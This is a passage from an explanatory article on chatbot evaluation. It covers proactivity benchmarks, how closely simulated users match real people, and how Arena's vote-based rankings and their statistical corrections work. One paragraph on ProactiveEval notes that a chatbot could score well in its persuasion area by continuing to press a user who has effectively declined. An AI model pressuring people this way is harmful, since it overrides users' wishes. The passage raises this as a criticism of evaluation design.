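- The assistant acted on it without being told.
- The assistant asked a specific question about it, and the user answered.
- The assistant did neither, so the user had to bring it up.

The proactivity score is the share of intentions in the first two categories. If a task has five intentions and the assistant acts on two, asks about one and leaves two to the user, it scores 60%. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items the assistant has met by the end.

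Completeness and proactivity scores can differ widely because the user eventually supplies whatever the assistant missed. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% on completeness but only 43.1% on proactivity. GPT-5.4 had the best proactivity score, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best completeness score, at 67.6%. The gap was largest for preparing legal work for handover, where the assistants averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could usually draft the document but often left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

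Earlier sessions mainly helped the assistants anticipate needs. When the researchers removed the related sessions before a task, three models' proactivity scores fell by an average of 9.5 points, while their completeness scores fell by only 2.5. An evaluator who measured only completeness would have seen little benefit from remembering the user.

As with the split requests, the hidden intentions can't include anything the user doesn't know, such as the customs rule. Unnecessary actions or questions also don't lower the proactivity score, so an assistant could raise it by adding every section that a document of that kind might need.

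### Needs outside the user's knowledge

*PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses things the user doesn't know to ask about. The system first writes an ordinary answer. A model trained on successful past conversations then lists relevant considerations that the user hasn't raised. A selection step keeps a limited number of them, and another model works these into the answer, with at most one question to the user.

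GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, relevance and how appropriate the unasked guidance was. The system, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, raised the average score from 2.19 to 3.86 on medical questions and from 2.34 to 4.06 on shopping requests. Its answers beat the unaided model's in 89% of medical comparisons and 93% of shopping comparisons. On programming problems, it beat the unaided model 84% of the time but lost to GPT-4 69% of the time, probably because programming problems already include most of what matters.

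The weak point is that a language model judges the answers. One person with type 1 diabetes asked what would probably happen if they caught the coronavirus. GPT-4's answer concentrated on blood sugar and insulin. The new system's answer added vaccination, precautions and other conditions that raise the risk, and GPT-5 rated it higher. Whether that patient needed the additions is a medical question, and a doctor who knew the case might have valued the closer attention to insulin. Without an expert's assessment, the score mainly shows that one language model rates answers higher when another adds such considerations.

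Kaur and colleagues also report that answers to medical and shopping questions get worse when they turn down the settings that control these additions. Their published figures support this for medicine, but for shopping, the Llama version's score rose from 3.96 to 4.17 as they turned the settings down.

Their check on longer conversations is small, with 12 simulated conversations in each area. The system won 11 in medicine, 9 in programming and all 12 in shopping. They say trust and perceived intrusiveness still need to be tested with people.

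In *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot starts the conversation. For each of 328 settings, it receives information about a person and an event that might call for help. In the first task, the chatbot chooses a goal and the steps towards it, and GPT-4o scores this plan out of ten against a reference answer. In the second, the chatbot receives a goal and has up to six turns to lead a simulated user to it.

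DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at choosing goals (7.60), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at leading users to them (9.01). Both models date from early 2025. Choosing goals was the harder part. In a smaller experiment, Claude's score for leading the user fell from 8.92 to 7.98 when Liu and colleagues withheld the goal.

The simulated users have low, medium or high agreeableness, and the less agreeable ones resist more. Liu and colleagues treat this resistance as added difficulty. But a person who keeps resisting may not want the help, and a chatbot that stopped for that reason would never reach the goal. This matters most in persuasion, one of the six areas, where a chatbot could score high by continuing to press someone who has effectively declined.

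### When an offer is worth making

An evaluator can make the cost of unwanted help explicit with a little arithmetic. Suppose a suggestion brings a benefit *b* if the need is real and has a cost *c* if it isn't, both compared with adding nothing. If *p* is the probability that the need is real, the average gain from making the suggestion is

*p* · *b* − (1 − *p*) · *c*.

This is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

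With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/4, so the chatbot should speak up if it estimates that the need is more than 25% likely to be real.

The formula is a simple version of an older principle, that an assistant should base its interventions on how confident it is and how serious an error would be. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits this principle to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

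In the packing example, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chatbot should mention the two days without storage unless it is at least 75% sure that the woman has arranged some. A missed customs inventory could be far more expensive. If *b* is 19 for that reminder, the threshold drops from 25% to 5%, and a brief mention is worthwhile even though the rule probably doesn't apply to her. For a tip about labelling boxes, *b* might be no larger than *c*, which puts the threshold at 50% or more.

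The two values also depend on how and when the chatbot makes the suggestion. The benefit shrinks if she would have noticed the problem in time anyway. The burden is small for one line at the end of a list and larger for three paragraphs after she has said goodbye. Ten suggestions that each pass the threshold could still make a bad reply if she stops reading before the one about her furniture.

### Cases where the right reply adds nothing

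A test can't measure the drawback of unnecessary suggestions unless some of its conversations need no extra help. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, the user would benefit from a suggestion in 30. An eager chatbot makes a suggestion in every conversation and meets a real need in 27 of those 30. A selective one makes 28 suggestions, of which 21 meet a real need and seven are unnecessary.

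| | Eager | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate where there is a need | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate where there is none | 100% | 10% |
| Share of all suggestions that don't help | 73% | 25% |
| Total gain with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | 8 | 56 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of cases needing no suggestion in which the chatbot makes one anyway. If the evaluator tests only the 30 conversations with a need, the eager chatbot scores much higher, even though it does barely more good overall than a chatbot that never adds anything. With *b* = 10, the two chatbots would score almost the same, at 197 and 203, so how restrained a chatbot should be depends on what is at stake.

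ProactBench contains only conversations like those 30. All scored sign-offs are graded as if there were something worth adding, so a reply that just wishes the user luck fails. The rule against generic suggestions prevents the crudest overreach, but a long reply can still pass. In one version of the hatchback conversation, GPT-5.5 passed with an 11-item equipment check, and the grading scale has no deduction for items the user didn't need. Harfi and colleagues want models to learn when initiative is welcome, and suggest combining the test with preferences from real users. π-Bench, ProactiveEval and PROPER's evaluation don't have a separate set of cases where adding nothing is right either, so none of the four can measure a false-alarm rate.

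One remedy would be to pair each scored moment with a version in which the user no longer needs the help. There, the user would mention that the car is already packed, with the projector stand on top. A short goodbye would pass, and loading advice would count as a false alarm. A chatbot would get credit only if it handled both versions correctly, so it couldn't earn credit by always giving advice or always staying silent.

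PARE, Nathani and colleagues' test, comes closer to measuring the downside of unrequested help. It has 143 scenarios on a simulated phone. The assistant watches what the user does and which notifications arrive, and at each turn it either waits or proposes a task. For example, after a text about running out of soap, it might offer to add soap to a half-finished shopping list. It can do the task only if the simulated user accepts.

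The last column of the table is the share of turns with a proposal multiplied by the share of proposals the user didn't accept.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios completed | Unaccepted proposals per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 8.4 |
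| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 11.7 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash completed almost the same share of scenarios, but Gemini made more than twice as many proposals that the user didn't accept. Counting only completed scenarios would have missed this difference.

Many of these proposals were premature rather than wrong. The user rejected 7.8% of Claude's proposals outright and put off another 17.8% to look for more information first. The user put off 74.7% of Gemma's proposals for the same reason. A user might do this when the assistant offers to schedule a meeting based on an email and the user has seen only the notification.

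These figures show how often a proposal failed, not how often the assistant spoke up on turns when it should have waited, so they still aren't false-alarm rates. To calculate a false-alarm rate, someone would have to label those turns separately. Harfi and colleagues describe ProAgentBench as a collection of more than 28,000 events from computer use. It covers the timing of interventions as well as their content, but its interventions are actions in apps rather than replies in a conversation.

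PARE's acceptance rates also depend on GPT-5-mini, which plays the user under instructions to be strict and to reject vague proposals. Nathani and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the user didn't change the ranking of the assistants. But they acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired and don't differ in how much they trust an assistant. Fatigue and trust both affect how a person reacts to repeated interruptions.

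## How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user always writes the user's messages, and in some tests it also rates the chatbot. Both the messages and the ratings can mislead an evaluator. If the simulated user volunteers facts that a real person would leave out, the chatbot looks better at gathering information than it is. If the same language model also rates the conversation, it may give high marks to an exchange that a person would have found tedious. Several research groups have had people take the simulated user's place to find out how large these errors are.

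### People playing the same customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, the customer-service test that checks a database at the end. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The chatbot, GPT-5.2 throughout, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customers, reaching 77.8% at best.

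Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index measures how closely simulated users resemble people by averaging six components, each scored out of 100. The "People" column shows how closely one group of people matched another.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
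| Information pattern | How much the user discloses, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | How often the chatbot succeeds at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the chatbot | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
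| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. UserLM-8B is a model trained specifically to imitate users.

Each of the first four components averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If *M* is the model's figure and *H* is the figure for people, the score for that measure is

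100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so its politeness score is 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. When a behaviour is rare, even a small difference in rates can lower the score sharply. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a model never does, the model scores zero on that measure.

A model can also have a low index but do well on the component an evaluator cares about. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, yet its task outcomes matched people's as closely as one group of people's matched another's. It may therefore be a better choice for estimating a success rate on these tasks than its index suggests.

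The four behavioural components correspond to four differences:

- **Style.** The models wrote long, uniformly polite messages. Only 1% of GPT-4o's had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.
- **Information.** The models gave more details, and gave them sooner. One person returning an air purifier identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and took three.
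- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B rarely did, and sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.
- **Errors.** When the chatbot brought up the wrong booking, one person just repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o apologised and told the chatbot to add three bags to a booking that wasn't the one it wanted to change.

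Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours by matching words and phrases in all the user's messages. Their figures for reactions to errors therefore include changes of plan and angry words that had nothing to do with a chatbot mistake.

The people were also playing a part. Someone who never owned the air purifier has little reason to lose their temper over it, so real customers may be more difficult than these participants. But a real customer knows what she ordered without checking an instruction sheet. The score of 92.7 measures how consistently people play assigned customers, and they may behave differently when the problem is their own.

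### Ratings and the automatic check

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the chatbot. GPT-5.1's answers to the same questions were much more favorable. On a three-option question about whether the chatbot seemed human, its average was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its average was also 0.83 points higher on a five-option question about willingness to use the chatbot again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so an evaluator can't correct its ratings by subtracting the same amount from all of them.

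τ-bench's automatic check didn't agree well with people either. Participants thought the chatbot had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. This doesn't prove that the check is wrong, because customers can't see the database and may not notice a mistake. Some of τ-bench's tasks and answer keys do contain errors, though.

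### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

A simulator that resembles the average participant may still be a poor substitute for particular groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the chatbot. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between the countries weren't significant.

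Simulated results also matched human results less closely for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty, took the gap between simulated and human success at each level, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for Standard American English.

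Simulated users and people need to be compared separately at each level of success, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. On tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants. Averaging the two levels gives 30% for simulated users and about 35% for people, a gap of about 5 points, although the separate gaps are 31 and 21 points.

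These gaps are probably due partly to chance. Seshadri and colleagues based each task's difficulty level on only five simulated runs, and a task with five failures in a row will sometimes have a success on the sixth. The difference in success between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups drew on the same set of tasks.

Conversations with simulated and human users also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the chatbot alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Users caused most of the human failures, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who read only simulated conversations would probably spend too little time making the chatbot better at helping confused users.

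The results also depended on which language model played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. TurnFlow's scores, which come from a simulated user guided by fixed rules, changed less after a similar swap.

### Better instructions and user profiles

To make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

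Simulated users have worked better when given detailed descriptions of individual users. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine chatbots on maths problems or documents and then rated the conversations. Simulated users repeated the tasks, and GPT-4o rated their conversations. Dou and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, one for each combination of chatbot and difficulty level or document type.

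Without a profile, simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote 16. With a profile of how the person interacts, the average fell to 24 words, and the rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For documents, a fuller profile that included the person's preferences raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated maths conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

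There are two reasons to be cautious about these correlations. First, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was about to imitate, and an evaluator with a new task would have no such conversation. Second, people gave most of the chatbots similar ratings for documents, apart from two weak Phi-3 models, so some of the agreement may come from recognising those two. Even when two people used the same chatbot for the same document topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

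Another approach changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a small model away from the habits it learned as an assistant. Thirty people rated the model's requests on brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information, and steering raised the average rating from 2.23 to 3.77 out of five. This shows that the requests look more like a user's, but the ratings don't measure whether a chatbot's test scores become more accurate.

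### Training a simulator on real messages

Developers train most language models to write the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side. They took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal in general terms, and trained UserLM to produce the user's messages from that goal and the conversation so far. UserLM also learned when to end a conversation, by producing a special marker where the real user had left.

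UserLM-8B's opening messages were about as varied as people's (94.6% against 94.0% on a measure of distinct words), while GPT-4o's were more repetitive (74.4%). GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when a second GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but the score would also fall if the simulated user garbled the problems.

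Suh and colleagues (May 2026) test whether simulated users help train a chatbot that real people prefer, instead of judging their realism directly. They trained copies of one small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

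They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two of the chatbots side by side for at least five turns, chose one each time, and continued from it. The chatbot trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, so this training had made no detectable difference. The chatbot trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

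A test with the role-playing simulator would not have shown this difference. The table shows how judge models scored the two trained chatbots out of 100, depending on who played the user.

| Simulated user in the test | Chatbot trained with role-player | Chatbot trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 72.9 | 82.5 |

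These results seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index, on which UserLM-8B scored well below GPT-4o. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow a sheet of names, order numbers and conditions, whereas UserLM learned from casual conversations and one-line goals. In some τ-bench conversations, it introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues tested writing and other open-ended requests, much closer to what their simulator learned from. Its advantage was even larger on WildBench, where the chatbot trained with it beat the original 68.4% of the time, but WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the training data.

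The two measures also reward different things. The index gives a simulator a higher score for matching people's average behaviour, while a chatbot in training may benefit from a wide range of behaviour, even in unrealistic proportions. Suh and colleagues leave τ-bench to future work, so nobody has yet tested these explanations by applying both measures to the same tasks.

Both studies use real people as the standard and find that role-playing models cooperate too readily. They also show that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an index of 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash had 74.7. Suh and colleagues got no significant improvement from a larger and newer role-playing model, although larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better chatbots. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was little better than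 a small 8-billion-parameter model at writing messages that could pass for a particular user's.

### Simulated users that report their satisfaction

When a reply disappoints real users, they often just rephrase the request without saying so. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues therefore trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, October 2026). Each assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the chatbot followed the instruction. WildChat's users never provided such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

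Naous, Boutilier and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with those that people gave in SimulatorArena. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40 for the trained simulators and between 0.24 and 0.34 for models of the same size that were only instructed to act as users. For the largest model, the improvement from training wasn't significant. These correlations aren't comparable with SimulatorArena's 0.77 because they cover individual conversations, which are much noisier than the group averages behind that figure.

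The ratings can also replace a separate judge model when developers train a chatbot. Doing so cut the computation by more than half, and the resulting chatbot did about as well on WildBench (41.4% of checklist items, compared with 41.1%). But the ratings cover only what a user could realistically notice, so they would leave out a need like the customs inventory.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) combines self-reported satisfaction with profiles inferred from the records of a Chinese chatbot's users. Each profile covers how often the person gives feedback, age, type of device, amount of use, stage of life, region and education. At each turn, the simulated user writes a message, rates four aspects of the experience (such as progress towards the goal) and decides whether to leave.

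Hong and colleagues tested the simulator by having it continue 150 real conversations from partway through and comparing its messages with what the real users wrote next. Giving it examples of real messages made its wording more realistic with 11 of the 12 language models they tried. But the examples improved the match with users' explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, for only three of the ten models with complete results.

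The ratings could also stop changing early in a conversation. With Hunyuan-3, whose writing style was the closest to real users', all four stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of conversations. Describing each point on the scale and requiring evidence for each rating seemed to help, reducing this to at most 5.7% of conversations. However, Hong and colleagues tested those instructions on different models, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement. An evaluator can check for this problem without human data by counting how often the ratings change.

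### Checking a simulator before relying on it

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for an evaluator who wants to use simulated users:

1. Choose a sample of the test's tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. Have people from the intended audience complete them with at least three chatbots.
2. Run the same tasks and chatbots with several simulators built in different ways, such as a role-playing model, one fine-tuned on real messages, and one that follows fixed rules. Several models with the same instructions may share the same faults.
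3. Compare the users' behaviour, the chatbots' success at each level of difficulty and the ratings separately.
4. Check whether each simulator puts the chatbots in the same order as people do, with similar gaps between them.
5. After using the results to improve a simulator, test it again with new people and new tasks.

The first step calls for several chatbots so that they can be ranked. The studies by Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each gave people only one chatbot, so they can show that simulated success rates are wrong, but not whether simulated users would pick the wrong chatbot.

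An invented example shows why averages aren't enough:

| Who plays the user | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 55% | 48% | 55% |
| Simulator 1 | 53% | 56% | 57% | 55% |
| Simulator 2 | 75% | 68% | 60% | 68% |

Simulator 1 matches the average success rate found with people but ranks the chatbots in reverse order. Simulator 2 overestimates success rates by about 13 points, but it ranks the chatbots correctly, and the gaps between them are nearly the same as with people. Simulator 2 is therefore the better choice for deciding which chatbot to release, though its figures would overstate how often that chatbot succeeds.

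*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulator could object as often as people do overall, yet object equally often whether the chatbot challenges or endorses the user's opinion. An evaluator can test for this by changing one thing about the chatbot and checking whether people and simulated users react in the same way.

The human sample has to be large enough to confirm the chatbots' ranking. With 100 conversations per chatbot and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two chatbots is about 14 points, so the sample couldn't reliably separate A from B. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to use most of the human conversations to compare pairs of chatbots that the simulators rank differently.

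## Ranking chatbots by people's votes

An arena has no need of a simulated user, because real people come to it with their own questions. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a free website that researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened in April 2023. It later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how a comparison, or battle, works:

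1. A person writes any message they like.
2. The site picks two chatbots and shows their replies side by side, without names.
3. The person votes, or continues the conversation until they have a preference.
4. There are four possible votes: the left chatbot is better, the right one is better, it's a tie, or both are bad.
5. The site reveals the names.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if people cast them while the chatbots are anonymous.

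### From votes to scores

A chatbot that has mostly faced weak opponents will have a high win rate, so Arena can't rank chatbots on win rates alone. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each chatbot a strength. If two chatbots have strengths *a* and *b*, the odds that a voter prefers the first are *a* to *b*, and the probability is

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

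This lets the site compare chatbots that have never been paired. If A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C by three to one, the model predicts that A would beat C by six to one, or 86% of the time.

Leaderboards usually convert these odds into points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The first chatbot's lead in points is

*d* = 400 · log₁₀(*a* / *b*),

and substituting this into the first formula gives

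*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, so the expected win rate is 1 / 1.56, or 64%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or an expected win rate of 91%.

Real votes never fit the formula exactly, so Arena chooses the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Adding 50 points to every chatbot's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1,500 therefore measures only how a chatbot compares with the others on the list, not how good it is in absolute terms.

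The formula covers only wins and losses, though Chiang and colleagues note that the method extends to ties. A simple way to include ties is to count each one as half a win for each chatbot. If "both are bad" counts the same way, it has the same effect on the two chatbots' scores as a tie vote from someone who found both excellent.

The scores also have a margin of error. If one chatbot wins 64 of 100 votes against another, its estimated lead is 100 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 176. With 6,400 wins in 10,000 votes, the interval narrows to 93 to 107. Since November 2025, Arena has listed each chatbot's position by score, along with the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. It treats two chatbots as tied if those ranges overlap.

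These margins matter because the top models have similar scores. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which implies a 51% win rate against it. The model in 15th place had 1,493 points, so voters with a preference would choose it over the leader about 45% of the time. The ranking is a weak guide to which of these 15 models would help a particular person most with a particular kind of task.

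### Adjusting for length and formatting

People may vote for a reply because it's longer or looks tidier. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate this effect by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. Alongside a score for each chatbot, the calculation fits an effect for length and one each for headers, bold text and lists. They measure the difference in length as

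(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Replies of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give about 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Suppose the length effect is 200 points and A's replies are always twice as long as B's. Length alone would then give A a lead of 200 × 0.33, or about 67 points. If A wins 60% of the votes, its lead is 70 points before the adjustment and only about 3 after it.

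Li and colleagues found that a response's length affected votes far more than its formatting did. After they adjusted the rankings for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

They also point out that the method is observational. Some replies are longer because they contain something worthwhile, such as the reasoning behind an answer. Others are longer because they meet an unstated need. If a packing list is longer because it warns the woman about the two days when her furniture has nowhere to go, the adjustment takes away some of the credit for the warning. It's best to look at both rankings and to be wary of a chatbot that does well on only one.

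Arena has since added other corrections. In July 2026, it launched a version of the ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

### What one vote says about a conversation

The conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at least 70% of them must have had exactly one. In most of those early votes, people therefore judged a single reply, though they could have continued the conversation.

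For some unstated needs, even a one-turn battle is good evidence. If one chatbot orders the packing list by room and the other by packing day, the woman can compare the two lists and choose. If only one chatbot points out the two days without storage, she'll notice that the other missed them.

But she can't penalize two chatbots that both leave out the customs inventory, and a chatbot that invents such a rule might win her vote as easily as one that reports a real rule.

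A different problem in longer battles is that one chatbot can benefit from the other's questions, because the user sends both the same messages. Suppose chatbot A writes a list straight away and chatbot B asks whether she has any pets. She answers that she has a cat. Chatbot A receives that answer too, and can add a carrier to the list it has already started. She may well vote for A because its list was quicker, even though B asked the question that improved it.

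A single vote at the end also can't show which turn decided it. She might prefer B for its question, A for its first draft and B again for the final list, but only a win for B would be recorded. A developer who wants to know what to improve would have to read the conversations or collect a vote at each turn, as Suh and colleagues did.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from the middle of ordinary conversations, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In 10% of sessions where someone is talking to a single chatbot, the site converts the chat into a battle between two randomly chosen models. These conversations already have some history, and their requests tend to be longer and harder. Arena uses only votes for one reply over the other, so these votes don't record how often both replies were unsatisfactory.

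In these votes, people favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates and removes both biases, much as it does with length. The second bias resembles the effect of borrowed histories in fixed-history tests.

### Voters who become harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used Arena's records to check whether the users had changed instead. Their November study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that did not change during that period, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter.

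For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking didn't change in the same way. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

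Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the two replies as having qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and has a minimum standard *r*. They vote "both are bad" if

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*,

and otherwise choose the better reply. Say the replies deserve 6 and 5 out of ten. A voter with a standard of 5.5 picks the first. A year later, the same voter has a standard of 6.5 and rejects both, but would still say that the first is better if pressed.

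The share could also have risen for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues tested several of them:

- **Different voters.** The rise was 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voters whom they could follow for at least a month, and 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote the later they arrived.
- **Different questions.** The rise remained after they accounted for language, subject and difficulty, and it appeared even for easy English questions.
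- **A strong model just before.** Seeing a better model in the previous battle didn't make the next vote harsher, so the change seems to come from long experience rather than immediate contrast.

This evidence has some gaps. The records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues had only broad labels for the questions, and people may have started asking harder questions within each label. The records also identify voters by network address, which several people in an office may share. Still, these gaps are unlikely to have produced the same rise in so many separate comparisons.

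Meanwhile, the models in the arena got much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would beat an average model from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of about 220 points. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so tracking only that share would have missed the improvement.

The same problem affects any absolute rating, including a survey that asks people whether a chatbot met their needs. Chen and colleagues address it by keeping some old models unchanged and having people judge them during the same period. For example, suppose 80% of people are satisfied with a chatbot in January and 76% in July. If satisfaction with an unchanged older version fell from 70% to 63% over the same months, the chatbot's lead grew from 10 points to 13, so it has probably improved even though its rating fell.

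Using Arena's data, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' battles and subtracted it from each model's own record, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The data end in August 2024, so the drift may be much faster or slower now, but an evaluator who keeps a reference model can measure it directly.

### Private tests and unequal data

Companies that advertise their ranking also have a reason to tune their models to it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's rules had made this easier for a few large companies. They examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the investigation.

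Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that companies could privately test unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and publish only the score they chose. The researchers counted 27 such models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

The best of many scores is biased upward even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 identical versions and a standard error of 5 points on each score, the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high by luck alone. The size of the bias depends on the standard error, which the two sides disagreed about. Singh and colleagues presented a simulation in which private testing raised a score by more than 100 points. Arena replied that they had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

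Arena's figure is close to the calculated value for that many votes, so the claimed 100 points looks much too high as an estimate of the effect of luck. But 11 points can still matter when models' scores are close. It would have lifted the fifth-placed model to third on the November 2026 list.

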